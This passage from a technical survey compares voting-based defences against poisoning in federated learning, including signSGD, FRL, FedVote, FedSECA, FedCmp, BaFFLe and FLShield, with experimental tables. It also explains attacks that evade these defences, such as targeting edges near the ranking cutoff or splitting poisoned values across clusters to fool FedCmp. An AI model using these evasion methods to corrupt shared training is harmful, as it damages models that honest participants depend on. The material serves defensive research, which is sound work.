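The value of $p$ varies between parameters and changes during training. If the noise follows a normal distribution, $p = 0.75$ requires a signal-to-noise ratio of about two thirds, and $p = 0.6$ requires about a quarter. Bernstein and colleagues measured this ratio while training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. After about 40 passes through the data, it was below 1.15 for every parameter. With normal noise, that would put $p$ below 0.88 and the limit on informed attackers below 43%. The limit approaches zero as a parameter's gradient vanishes, but a wrong vote then does less harm because each step barely changes the error.

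Larger batches help if random noise is the problem. Raising $p$ from 0.6 to 0.75 takes about seven times as many examples per batch. Mengoli and colleagues tested the effect of batch size with 27 clients learning to read handwritten digits. The attackers pooled their own gradients to estimate the true sign, then voted against it. With batches of 64, the model did not learn when more than 33% of clients were malicious. With batches of 256, it failed at 48%, but with batches of 512 it still learned at that level. The researchers ran each setting only once, but the pattern matches the formula.

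Clients can also reduce noise by voting according to momentum, a running average of their recent gradients. In Akoun and Meyer's tests on handwritten digits, plain signSGD became less accurate when more than 30% of clients were informed attackers. With momentum, its accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training, even when almost half of the clients were malicious.

Neither remedy solves the problem of non-IID data. If a client's data favour the wrong direction for a parameter, using more of those data only makes its wrong vote more consistent. In the earlier ten-client example, four of the seven honest clients had the right sign, so $p$ was 0.57 and the limit was one eighth. If fewer than half of the honest clients have the right sign, the vote picks the wrong direction even without attackers. This can happen when one client in ten has a large gradient in one direction and the rest have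 small gradients in the other, as in the example with 50 and −1. The convergence proofs exclude this case by assuming that every client's gradient is an unbiased estimate of the same true gradient.

Anyone considering a sign vote should therefore estimate $p$ first. One way is to simulate clients with realistically uneven data and count how often the signs of their gradients match the sign of the pooled gradient. Averaging this match rate over all parameters would hide the ones with the closest votes, so its distribution across parameters matters too.

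### Ranking the edges of a fixed network

Federated Ranking Learning (FRL), introduced by Mozaffari and colleagues, lets clients vote with more than a plus or a minus. The server starts with a large neural network whose weights are random and never change. Training chooses which edges, or connections between neurons, to keep. This can work because a large random network usually contains a smaller one that performs well without adjusting its weights.

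Each client gives every edge a score and adjusts the scores on its own data, raising an edge's score if keeping the edge reduces the error. It then sends the server a ranking of the edges in each layer. An edge gets 0 points for last place, 1 for second to last and so on. The server adds up the points and keeps the edges with the highest totals. In the main experiments, it keeps half of all edges. Clients start the next round from the combined ranking.

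Mozaffari and colleagues illustrate this with three clients and six edges:

| Edge | Points from client 1 | Total from all three clients | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 1 | 5 | 12 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 11 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | No |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | Yes |

This format limits what an attacker can do. Every client must hand out the same points, here 0 to 5, exactly once each. An attacker cannot give an edge more than 5 points, and can raise one edge only by lowering others. Four edges allow only 24 rankings, whereas an ordinary update of four parameters could contain almost any numbers.

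The theoretical guarantee is limited. Mozaffari and colleagues bound the chance that the server drops a good edge, but they assume that each malicious client sees only its own data, much like a blind attacker. They also analyse a simpler vote, in which the server keeps an edge if more than half of the clients have it in their top half. With 25 clients, five of them malicious, and a 75% chance that an honest client has the edge in its top half, the bound is 29%. They argue that the bound also holds for the full ranking because rankings contain more information, but their own example casts doubt on this. Clients 2 and 3 gave edge 4 a total of 8 points, so both must have had it in their top half, and the simpler vote would have kept it. Under the full ranking, the server dropped it because client 1 ranked it last.

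In the experiments, the server picked 25 clients per round for 2,000 rounds. CIFAR-10 was divided among 1,000 clients with non-IID data (a Dirichlet α of 1), and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, among 3,400. The server was given the exact share of malicious clients when it used Multi-Krum or trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. The figures are percentages of test examples classified correctly.

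| Method | CIFAR-10, no attack | 10% malicious | 20% malicious | FEMNIST, no attack | 10% malicious | 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 85.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 85.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 84.9 | 56.3 | 20.5 | 85.2 | 72.7 | 56.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 84.7 | 58.8 | 25.6 | 85.2 | 80.9 | 23.7 |
| signSGD | 79.1 | 39.7 | 10.0 | 79.3 | 76.7 | 55.1 |
| FRL | 85.3 | 79.0 | 69.5 | 84.2 | 83.0 | 65.8 |

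SignSGD lost half of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 10% of clients were malicious, and with 20% it did no better than random guessing among the ten classes. On handwritten digits, a simpler task, it still reached 96.2% accuracy with 20% malicious clients. These results are consistent with a lower $p$ on harder tasks, although Mozaffari and colleagues did not measure $p$.

FRL did better than the other methods in every attacked case in the table and gave some protection against backdoors. In one CIFAR-10 test with 2% of clients malicious, the backdoor worked 83% of the time under plain averaging and 49% under FRL, which is still often enough to be usable. The method also depends on clients sending complete rankings. When they sent only the top half to save bandwidth, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78% without an attack and 42% with 10% malicious clients.

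### Edges near the cutoff

Each method in that comparison faced a different attack. For FRL, the malicious clients combined their honest rankings and submitted the result in reverse order, which Mozaffari and colleagues considered the worst case. In *Not All Edges are Equally Robust*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that other attacks do much more damage.

The weakness is that a small change in points can remove an edge just above the cutoff, even though a minority can't remove one far above it. In the six-edge example, edge 5 beat edge 4 by one point. In a model for handwritten digits, the gap between an edge's total and the cutoff ranged from 0 to 5,616 points. Attackers who reverse the entire ranking waste most of their influence on edges they can't move. They can avoid this by targeting edges near the cutoff.

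Gong and colleagues tested such an attack with 20% of clients malicious. They used IID data, which normally make poisoning harder, and the attackers did not see any honest rankings.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | After reversed rankings | After attack on close contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.6% | 98.0% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 73.0% | 24.2% |
| Clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) | 81.1% | 73.3% | 39.9% |
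| Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 78.1% | 66.6% | 34.4% |

Halving the proportion of malicious clients from 20% to 10% only reduced the relative drop in CIFAR-10 accuracy from 72% to 65%. Non-IID data made the attack stronger because honest clients agreed less, which left more edges near the cutoff. Even a version of Min-Max adapted to rankings, given all the honest clients' submissions, halved CIFAR-10 accuracy. The earlier results for FRL therefore measure its resistance to one fairly weak attack.

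Adding similarity tests did not stop the attack. Gong and colleagues combined FRL with seven existing defences, including FLTrust, FoolsGold and Multi-Krum, and the attack still removed 65% to 72% of the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also designed a filter that rejects clients whose chosen edges overlap too little with those of other clients. On CIFAR-10, the filter had a false rejection rate of around 20% and reduced accuracy from 85% to 76% even without an attack. The attack still removed 65% of the remaining accuracy. Honest clients also disagree about edges near the cutoff, so disagreement there is weak evidence that a client is malicious.

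A test of any per-parameter vote should therefore include an attack on the parameters where the vote is closest. The average margin is a poor measure of this risk, since a model can fail when a minority of its edges change. In the digit experiment, the attack replaced about 30% of the edges in the final network.

### Voting on the weights themselves

*Federated Learning via Plurality Vote* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2021) presents FedVote, in which clients vote on the value of each weight instead of the direction to move it. The final model uses only the weights −1 and +1, or −1, 0 and +1 in the ternary version, so it is small enough to run on cheap devices.

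During training, each client keeps a value between −1 and +1 for every weight. Before sending the value, the client randomly rounds it to +1 or −1, so that 0.6 becomes +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. The server can take the majority vote as the finished weight. For further training, it uses a soft vote, sending back the share of clients that voted +1. Clients convert this share into a new starting value, so 80% becomes 0.6.

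Yue and colleagues prove that a single majority vote becomes reliable quickly as clients are added. If clients' errors are independent and the average chance of error is $s < 1/2$, then

$$P(\text{wrong weight}) \leq \left[2s\,e^{1-2s}\right]^{K/2}$$

With $s = 0.25$, this is 14% for 20 clients and less than 0.01% for 100. The formula also reproduces the limit for informed attackers. If attackers are always wrong and honest clients are right with probability $p$, then $s < 1/2$ exactly when $f/K < 1 - 1/(2p)$.

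The soft vote loses much of this protection. Random rounding preserves each value on average, so the expected result is the mean of the clients' unrounded values. Suppose ten clients take part and the seven honest ones all hold 0.6. Three attackers who always vote −1 reduce the expected new value to 0.12, whereas a majority vote would still usually give +1. Each attacker's influence is limited, unlike in ordinary averaging, but accumulates over rounds. Yue and colleagues therefore expect plain FedVote to perform poorly against several attackers.

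Their remedy, Byzantine-FedVote, weights each client's votes by a credibility score based on the majority's decisions. It needs neither a trusted dataset nor an estimate of the number of attackers, but the majority must be right often enough for the scores to be reliable. They report that it resists attacks much better than existing methods when close to half of the clients are malicious. It is meant for small groups of organisations that take part repeatedly.

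FedVote's main measured benefit is communication efficiency. For the same amount of data uploaded, it improved accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10 by 15–20% over signSGD, 25–30% over federated averaging, and 5–10% over FedPAQ, which compresses ordinary updates. These figures are for training without attackers, so they support using FedVote when bandwidth is scarce but don't show that it resists poisoning.

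### Electing a sign, then averaging

FedSECA, which Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues (2024) describe in *FedSECA*, uses a vote to choose a direction for each parameter but keeps the size of the updates that agree with it. It starts by comparing every pair of clients and recording +1 if they have the same sign on more than half of the parameters, or −1 if they differ on more than half. A client's voting weight, called its concordance ratio, is the average of its results, with negative averages set to zero:

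$$\rho_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K} \operatorname{sign}\big(\omega(g_k, g_l)\big)\right)$$

where $\omega$ is the share of parameters on which two clients agree minus the share on which they disagree. Suppose three honest clients mostly agree with one another and two attackers send the opposite signs. Each honest client agrees with three clients, counting itself, and disagrees with two, so its weight is 0.2. The attackers' average is −0.2, so they lose their votes entirely. However, an attacker that matches the honest clients on 60% of parameters keeps its full weight and can vote as it likes on the rest.

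The server then chooses a sign for each parameter by weighted vote and averages only the values with that sign. Since an attacker could send a huge value with the winning sign, the server first clips each update to the median length and caps each value at the median size for its parameter. It also discards the smallest 90% of values in each client's update, which are mostly noise.

Benjamin and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each one contributes. Five clients with non-IID data, two of them malicious, trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives F1 scores.

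| Version | No attack | "A little is enough" | Reversed average | Fang attack | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FedSECA | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Equal voting weights | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| No sign election | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| No size limits or discarding of small values | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.02 |

The weighted vote was essential against the reversed average attack, where giving every client an equal vote was as bad as having no vote. The size limits and the discarding of small values controlled the other three attacks, and the weighted vote made almost no difference there. FedSECA therefore needs both the vote and these thresholds to resist all four attacks, although the thresholds also account for most of the accuracy lost when nobody attacks.

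The full method also withstood every attack tested on satellite images, with two of seven clients malicious. With no attack, it was less accurate than plain averaging on skin images from six hospitals, possibly because it discards small differences that matter for diagnosis. In a test with 64 clients, it still worked when 48% of them were malicious but failed once more than half were.

Comparing every pair of clients takes much more computation as the number of clients grows. A round with 100 clients requires 4,950 comparisons, and one with 1,000 requires almost 500,000, each covering every parameter in the model. Benjamin and colleagues therefore recommend FedSECA for collaborations between organisations, which usually involve fewer than 100 clients, rather than for training across thousands of phones.

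## Counting votes from how the updates group together

The per-parameter votes described so far decide how to change the model. A server can instead use the parameters to judge the clients. For each of many parameters, it groups clients whose values are close together, then counts how often each client falls in a given group. The clients cast no votes, so an attacker can influence the count only through its updates.

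Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FedCmp*, designed such a vote to catch informed attacks. A client's position across many parameters may look unusual even when each value in its poisoned update looks ordinary.

### How FedCmp counts

In each round, the server picks 40 parameters at random from one late layer of the network. It takes the clients' values for one parameter and sorts them into three groups with k-means, an algorithm that gathers numbers around a chosen number of centres. It then merges neighbouring groups into a low and a high cluster, keeping the two as equal in size as possible, and gives one vote to every client in one of them. After repeating this for all 40 parameters, it runs k-means again on the vote totals to split the clients into two groups. It averages the updates of the larger group and discards the rest. (The published pseudocode averages the smaller group,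 which contradicts the text and would let the attackers in.)

Suppose there are six clients and four parameters, and the low cluster gets the votes. Clients E and F are malicious. For each parameter, they send the honest clients' average minus 5. A tick marks a vote.

| Client | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −7 ✓ | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 6 | −12 ✓ | 10 | 1 |
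| C | −9 ✓ | 8 | 2 | −5 ✓ | 2 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| E | −3 ✓ | −2 ✓ | −5 ✓ | 0 ✓ | 4 |
| F | −3 ✓ | −2 ✓ | −5 ✓ | 0 ✓ | 4 |

The attackers never send the lowest or highest value, so a test for outliers on any one parameter would flag an honest client. The totals still split into 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the honest clients and 4 and 4 for the attackers, so the server keeps the four honest clients.

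The server identifies the attackers from the gap between the vote totals, assuming that they are the smaller group. A high total alone does not identify an attacker. If the server had given the votes to the high cluster, the honest clients would have 3, 3, 2 and 4 votes and the attackers none, but the two groups would be the same.

### Why computed updates keep a steadier position

An honest client's values come from training on its own data, so they rank high among clients on some parameters and low on others, especially when the data are non-IID. An attacker using "a little is enough" (LIE) calculates every value with the same formula, such as the honest average minus half a standard deviation, so it ranks in about the same place on each parameter. Attackers who work together also tend to send similar values, so they receive their votes as a group.

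Using many parameters makes the gap between attackers and honest clients clearer. If 8 of 20 clients are attackers who always land in the low cluster, and the two clusters are equal in size, the low cluster has room for only two of the 12 honest clients on each parameter. Over 40 parameters, an honest client gets about 7 votes on average and an attacker gets 40. The gap may be less reliable in practice because parameters in the same layer often move together, so an honest client's position on one parameter can predict its position on the next.

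*STAR-FL* (2026) provides some independent support for the idea that poisoned updates are more alike, reporting that poisoned updates to the final layer were more uniform than honest ones. The explanation fits Gaussian noise less well, because independent random values have no steady position. Wang and colleagues argue that such values lie so far from the honest ones that they still end up in separate clusters.

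### Results on either side of one half

Wang and colleagues simulated 50 clients with moderately non-IID data (a Dirichlet α of 1). Each round included 20 clients, 8 of them malicious. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and CIFAR-10. The five attacks were Fang, LIE, Min-Max, Gaussian noise, and AGR-tailored, which is related to Min-Max and designed to move the combined update as far as possible.

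The next table shows how the errors on handwritten digits changed with the share of malicious clients. Each pair gives the false rejection rate, then the missed attack rate, in per cent.

| Attack | 5% malicious | 20% | 40% | 50% | 65% | Best accuracy at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang | 1.3 / 1 | 0.1 / 0 | 0.1 / 0 | 60 / 60 | 100 / 100 | 18.1% |
| LIE | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 54 / 54 | 100 / 100 | 74.8% |
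| AGR-tailored | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 47 / 47 | 100 / 100 | 97.4% |
| Min-Max | 8.6 / 4 | 0.7 / 1 | 0.8 / 1 | 54.6 / 57 | 96.3 / 100 | 10.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 54 / 54 | 100 / 100 | 11.5% |

Error rates are close to zero when 40% of clients are malicious, around half at 50% and almost 100% at 65%. According to Wang and colleagues, the votes still separate the two groups at 50% and above, but the server no longer has a reliable way to choose which one to keep. The two error rates of 54% probably mean that it kept the wrong group in 54 of the 100 rounds. *STAR-FL* rejects the cluster whose members are most alike instead of relying on cluster size. That could work against a uniform malicious majority, but attackers could defeat it by making their updates less alike.

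In the AGR-tailored results at 65%, the server rejected every honest update and accepted every poisoned one, yet the model reached 97.4% accuracy. The attack evidently did little damage to the digit model, so catching it there shows that the vote can detect the attack, but not that it protected the model.

Fashion-MNIST is a better test of protection because the same attack reduced the accuracy of plain averaging to 10%. The comparison includes FLAME, FLTrust, MoNNA and ARC. In MoNNA, the server averages the updates closest to a reference update, and in ARC it clips the longest updates. The figures are the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, so they may hide a later decline.

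| Attack | FedCmp | Plain averaging | FLAME | FLTrust | MoNNA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 86.9 | 86.5 | 85.1 | 87.6 | 87.2 |
| Fang | 86.6 | 73.2 | 76.2 | 76.9 | 84.6 | 74.1 |
| LIE | 86.0 | 67.1 | 78.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 68.4 |
| AGR-tailored | 86.9 | 10.0 | 81.6 | 84.2 | 86.6 | 10.5 |
| Min-Max | 87.1 | 77.4 | 85.0 | 83.0 | 80.3 | 78.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 86.6 | 72.5 | 85.4 | 84.2 | 86.5 | 86.6 |

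FedCmp has its clearest lead against LIE, where it beats the next best method by almost 8 percentage points. Against AGR-tailored and Gaussian noise, MoNNA does about as well. Wang and colleagues report a similar overall pattern on CIFAR-10, except that every method lost accuracy when most clients held only one class (α = 0.01). Repeated clustering also made FedCmp's rounds longer than those of simpler methods.

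These experiments had the same number of attackers in every round, so the results at 40% leave out the occasional rounds in which random selection would give attackers a majority. *DROP* (2025) criticises an earlier defence for a similar setup, with exactly four malicious and six honest clients in every round.

### How much depends on the settings

The near-zero errors depend on choosing the right layer and number of groups before merging. The next table again gives false rejection and missed attack rates on handwritten digits, for a four-layer model with 40% of clients malicious.

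| Layer | Groups before merging | Min-Max | AGR-tailored | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 37.4 / 65 | 6.8 / 7 | 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 20.8 / 33 | 12.4 / 16 | 0 / 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 18.1 / 28 | 7.8 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.8 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 9.1 / 13 | 43.3 / 86 | 0.4 / 53.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.4 / 2 | 41.2 / 78 | 0.5 / 5.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.8 / 1 | 37.8 / 66 | 43.3 / 73.4 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 / 0 | 36.3 / 60 | 40.1 / 76.1 |

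When the server used the first layer, it accepted 65% of the Min-Max updates, and the model never exceeded 30% accuracy. Wang and colleagues think the last layer works best because honest clients' parameters vary most there. With only two groups, extreme values can take up a whole group, while too many groups blur the difference between honest and malicious clients. That may explain why three groups work well, but it is worrying that using two or five instead raises the missed attack rate for AGR-tailored attacks from zero to about 80%.

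The best settings come from tests with the same attacks that Wang and colleagues used to evaluate the method, whereas a real server has to choose them without knowing which attack to expect. *FedSurrogate* (2026), a backdoor defence, automates part of this choice. In every round, the server measures how much the clients' updates disagree in direction within each layer, then clusters the updates using only the five layers where they disagree most. Non-IID data also cause disagreement, so these may not always be the layers that reveal an attack.

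### An attack on the vote itself

None of the five attacks targets the vote totals. An attacker who knows how FedCmp works could try to avoid landing in the same cluster for every parameter. In the six-client example, suppose E and F still subtract 5 from the honest average for parameters 1 and 3 but add 5 for parameters 2 and 4. They then land in the high cluster for half of the parameters, and all six clients finish with two votes. The server can no longer tell them apart, even though every poisoned value is as far from the honest average as before.

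The attackers would not need to know which 40 parameters the server will pick, since they could choose a side at random for each parameter in the model. They might do less damage this way because they could not always push in the most harmful direction, but only an experiment could show how much less. Attackers can also make their updates differ from one another. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing attack, DMPA, that gives different groups of malicious clients different changes in order to escape clustering.

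FedCmp's results should therefore be treated as evidence only about attackers who do not adapt to it. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) gives a general reason for caution, because it reports an adaptive attack that broke each of the existing defences evaluated in the paper.

### When nobody attacks

FedCmp always splits the vote totals into two groups, even if every client is honest. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the server then discards what they describe as a small number of honest updates. They report the resulting loss of accuracy but not the false rejection rate. With 20 honest clients whose totals spread evenly around 20 votes, a split near the middle would typically put about eight in the smaller group, giving a false rejection rate of around 40%.

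FedCmp was only 1.1 percentage points less accurate than plain averaging on Fashion-MNIST, and it was usually more accurate under attack than without one. During an attack, the attackers form the smaller group, so the server is less likely to split the honest clients. But a small average drop in accuracy could hide a larger drop for a class that only a few clients hold.

*EnCAgg* avoids the forced split by using density-based clustering, which finds however many dense groups there are. The server then needs at least two clients it knows to be honest, so that it can recognise the honest group. *AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016), an older method, splits the clients' values for each parameter into two clusters and ignores the parameter if the cluster centres are too close together. A client that lands in the smaller cluster on more than half of the remaining parameters is judged malicious.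 Here a high count does indicate guilt, and the server need not exclude anyone when few parameters divide clearly. However, someone has to set the minimum distance between centres for each dataset. It was 0.02 for handwritten digits and 0.0045 for traffic signs.

### Data poisoning and backdoors

Wang and colleagues concede that FedCmp offers limited protection against data poisoning and backdoors. The vote can miss these attacks because a client with corrupted data still trains its model, so its values may change as much as an honest client's. A backdoor may also affect only a few parameters, and the server checks just 40.

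AUROR detected data poisoning in an easy case, where each malicious client filled its whole dataset with copies of one digit under the wrong label. When 10% to 30% of clients were malicious, the server identified them all, and accuracy fell by at most 3 percentage points. The parameters that clearly divided the clients into groups were all in the final layer. An attacker who mislabels only part of their data would be harder to detect, although Shen and colleagues found that such an attack does less harm.

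In *Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems*, Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) count votes by layer to catch backdoors that look normal across the whole model. The server first uses simple measurements to divide clients into trusted, suspicious and malicious. For each layer, it then splits the suspicious clients into two clusters and decides which is honest, mainly by closeness to the trusted clients' average and by past behaviour, because honest clients with non-IID data may be less alike than attackers. In the experiments, the server accepts a suspicious client that is in the honest cluster for at least 60% of layers.

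Ma and colleagues report much lower backdoor success rates with competitive accuracy when 6 of 20 clients were malicious. However, the server always rejected the lowest-scoring 20% of clients before the vote, so it would reject at least 20% of honest clients even if nobody attacked. The server also relied on clients to report their own measurements truthfully. A 60% requirement could miss a backdoor confined to one or two layers, since the client would pass on all the others.

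### Voting rejected clients back in

Grouping updates most disadvantages honest clients with rare data, whose updates may lie as far from the rest as an attacker's. In *Preventing harm to the rare in combating the malicious*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024) propose a two-stage framework that uses a vote to readmit these clients.

For each client's model, the server first adds up the squared distances to all the others, then keeps the models with the lowest totals, five out of ten in the experiments. It sends the rejected models to all the clients, which test them on their own data. A client votes for a rejected model if it is at least as accurate as the global model, and the server restores any model that gets more than half of the votes. To save time, training continues while the clients vote, so a restored model may be from an earlier round. A separate learning system sets its weight.

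Jiang and colleagues tested this with seven ordinary clients, two malicious clients and one honest client that had all the training images of one class, such as the zeros in the handwritten digits. The table shows how often each method excluded this honest client and how often it let in poisoned models. The new framework's figures are for its best version.

| Attack | Rare-data client excluded: Multi-Krum | FLAME | With vote | Poisoned models admitted: Multi-Krum | FLAME | With vote |
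|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 100% | 100% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LIE | 100% | 100% | 24% | 22% | 19% | 9% |
| Min-Max | 100% | 100% | 26% | 17% | 29% | 10% |
| Fang | 100% | 100% | 36% | 35% | 30% | 15% |

The distance-based methods never used the rare client's model, and the resulting global models could not recognise its class. The vote usually brought the client's model back, but the global model still could not recognise the class when returning models got a fixed weight of one sixth. Only the versions with learned weights succeeded.

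The lower rate of poisoned models admitted is harder to explain. Clients vote only on models that the server has already rejected, so a poisoned model that passes the distance test is never voted on. The vote can therefore reduce false rejections but should not directly reduce missed attacks. The paper is inconsistent about what happens after a vote. Its formula combines the models readmitted by the vote with those that passed the distance test, whereas its algorithm combines them with the previous global model. The algorithm would leave out some poisoned models that had passed the test, which might explain the lower rate.

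The result also depends on what the voters can test. Jiang and colleagues added examples of every class, taken from a small outside dataset, to each client's test data. Without these, most clients would have no zeros to test on, so they would see no benefit from a model that recognises zeros and might vote against it if it did slightly worse on other digits. The malicious clients also voted at random instead of trying to exclude the rare client or readmit each other.

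## Having clients test models on their own data and vote

A server that compares updates has no evidence beyond the updates themselves. Clients can add evidence by testing models on their own data, which Jiang and colleagues used to readmit honest clients with rare data. In most defences of this kind, the server picks some clients as validators, sends them one or more models and combines their verdicts. The main design choice is what the validators test.

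### What to test

Testing the combined model protects privacy best, because it works with secure aggregation and nobody has to see an individual client's update. But rejecting the model also discards every honest update in that round. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10 per round, at least one malicious client takes part in about two-thirds of rounds. *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) warns that attackers could poison every round, so that validators keep rejecting the model and training stalls.

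If validators test each update separately, the server can drop the poisoned ones and keep the rest. But the validators then receive other clients' models, and a malicious validator may be able to reconstruct training images from them. An honest model trained on unusual data may also perform badly on other clients' data. Kabir and colleagues therefore have validators test blends of several updates.

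| Model tested | Who sees individual updates | What a rejection discards | What each validator downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined model | Nobody, with secure aggregation | The whole round | One new model, plus any earlier ones needed for comparison |
| Blend of several updates | The server | The updates behind that blend | One model per blend it tests |
| Single update | The server and validators, unless special hardware hides them | One update | One model per client |

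### Voting on the combined model

In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), validators compare the new combined model with recent models that passed earlier votes. A normal round should change the error rate for each class only slightly, but a new backdoor may change it sharply for one or two classes, even on inputs without the trigger.

For each class $y$, a validator measures two errors: the share of its examples that belong to the class but that the model labels as something else, and the share that the model wrongly puts in the class. It then calculates how much each error has changed:

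$$v_y = \operatorname{err}_y(G_{t-1}) - \operatorname{err}_y(G_t)$$

With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers per round. Suppose a validator has 500 images, and the old model misclassified five of the cars. If the new model misclassifies six, that error rises by 0.2 percentage points. If it misclassifies 20, the error rises by 3 points.

The validator treats the 20 numbers as a point and compares it with the points from earlier rounds. It uses the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours. If the factor is higher than the recent average, the validator votes to reject the model. If reject votes reach a quorum, the server discards the round and training continues from the previous model.

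Andreina and colleagues tested this with 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and 3,550 on FEMNIST, using non-IID data for both (a Dirichlet α of 0.9). In each round, ten clients trained and ten validated, with a quorum of five votes in the main tests. A single attacker sent a backdoored update in three rounds of each run. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor made the model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds, and no validator had any such images. On FEMNIST, it made the model misclassify one whole class as another, which is easier to notice.

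The results depended heavily on how many earlier rounds the validators considered. The false rejection rate here is the share of clean rounds the server discarded, because discarding a clean round excludes all its honest updates.

| Rounds of history | CIFAR-10: false rejection | CIFAR-10: missed attacks | FEMNIST: false rejection | FEMNIST: missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
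| 20 | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

A history of twenty rounds worked well on both datasets, but Andreina and colleagues chose that length after seeing these results. A shorter history made the defence useless on FEMNIST, and a longer one let most attacks through on CIFAR-10. Someone using the method on a new task would have to find the right length without knowing the attack.

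The comparison with a setup where only the server tests the model is stronger evidence for voting. With 20 rounds of history on CIFAR-10, the server rejected 11% to 19% of clean rounds, while the clients' vote rejected 2% to 3%. This difference could be explained by validators making mistakes independently. If each of ten validators had an independent 19% chance of rejecting a clean round, five or more would reject the same one only about 3% of the time.

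### How many lying validators BaFFLe can tolerate

Malicious validators can vote against clean models to stop training, or for poisoned ones to protect an attack. Suppose there are $V$ validators, $m$ of them malicious, and $q$ votes are enough to reject a model. If honest validators never make mistakes, the quorum must satisfy

$$m < q \leq V - m$$

The left side prevents the malicious validators from rejecting a clean model by themselves, and the right side ensures the honest ones can reject a poisoned model without help. With ten validators, three of them malicious, any quorum from four to seven works.

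Honest validators make mistakes, especially when the attacker prepares for the test. Andreina and colleagues tried an attacker who adjusted the backdoored update until it passed the test on the attacker's own data. The clients' vote missed 11% of these attacks in one of three versions of the experiment and none in the other two. However, some attacks got past as many as half of the validators. Andreina and colleagues conclude that the vote can tolerate at most three malicious validators out of ten, because the honest validators who notice an attack must outnumber the malicious ones.

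Even the limit of three lying validators may be optimistic. If three validators lie and half of the seven honest ones notice the attack, a poisoned model would get three or four votes against it. That is below the quorum of five used in the main tests, so the server would accept the model. The limit was also estimated from honest validators' votes, not tested with lying ones.

Rieger and colleagues found BaFFLe much weaker in their own test on CIFAR-10. Their attackers trained backdoored models to stay close to the global model, and the backdoor worked 80% of the time. But Rieger and colleagues started BaFFLe's 30-round warm-up at round 100. When Andreina and colleagues trained a model from scratch, they waited 500 rounds, because error rates change too much before then. The failure may be due partly to the early start and partly to the stealthier attack.

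### Scoring blends of updates

In FLShield, the server has two ways of creating the models that validators test. For small systems, it makes one model per client by blending one quarter of that client's update with three quarters of a weighted average of the others. The average gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction to the client's, and none to those that point the opposite way. For large systems, the server groups similar updates with k-means and averages each group.

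Validators report how much each blend reduces the model's loss on each class, compared with the previous global model. Loss is the error measure that the model is trained to reduce. Unlike accuracy, it reflects how confident the model is in the right answer. Scoring each class separately prevents a validator's most common class from dominating its report. A validator tests 10 to 30 examples per class. If it has fewer than 10 for a class, it leaves that class blank and the server estimates the missing value.

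The server discards reports that look unlike the rest and averages the others. It ranks the blends by how well each performs on its worst class, since a targeted attack may damage only one class, and keeps the top half. It then clips and averages the original updates that went into those blends. Averaging the blends themselves would let some poison through. In one test, this raised the backdoor's success rate from 0.4% to 51%, even though attackers had contributed only 8.6% of the accepted blends.

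The server averages the sizes of these reports, so they are not strictly votes. The filter has to stop a single validator from having a large effect by reporting extreme values. Kabir and colleagues tested the filter against two kinds of false report, with 40% of clients malicious. In one, malicious validators used optimisation to find reports that would promote poisoned models while staying close to the honest reports. In the other, they made small changes to truthful reports to try to lift poisoned models into the top half.

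They tried both lies with both versions of FLShield, against label flipping and against a backdoor whose trigger the attackers had split among themselves. FLShield blocked every poisoned update in seven of the eight combinations. In the eighth, which used grouped updates and small changes to truthful reports, it missed 10% of the poisoned updates, but the backdoor worked only 2.5% of the time.

The filter was essential to these results. In a CIFAR-10 test, attackers relabelled cars as trucks and lied in their reports. With the filter, the server caught every poisoned update and the model recognised 83% of cars. Without it, the server missed 90% of poisoned updates and the model recognised only 16% of cars.

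FLShield's weakness is its false rejection rate. The version with one blend per client rejected 13% of honest updates in these tests, partly because it always keeps only half of the blends, even though more than half of the clients were honest. If nobody attacked, it would discard about half of the honest updates. Kabir and colleagues found little loss of overall accuracy under attack, but clients with unusual data could still lose out.

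### How CrowdGuard's clients decide their votes

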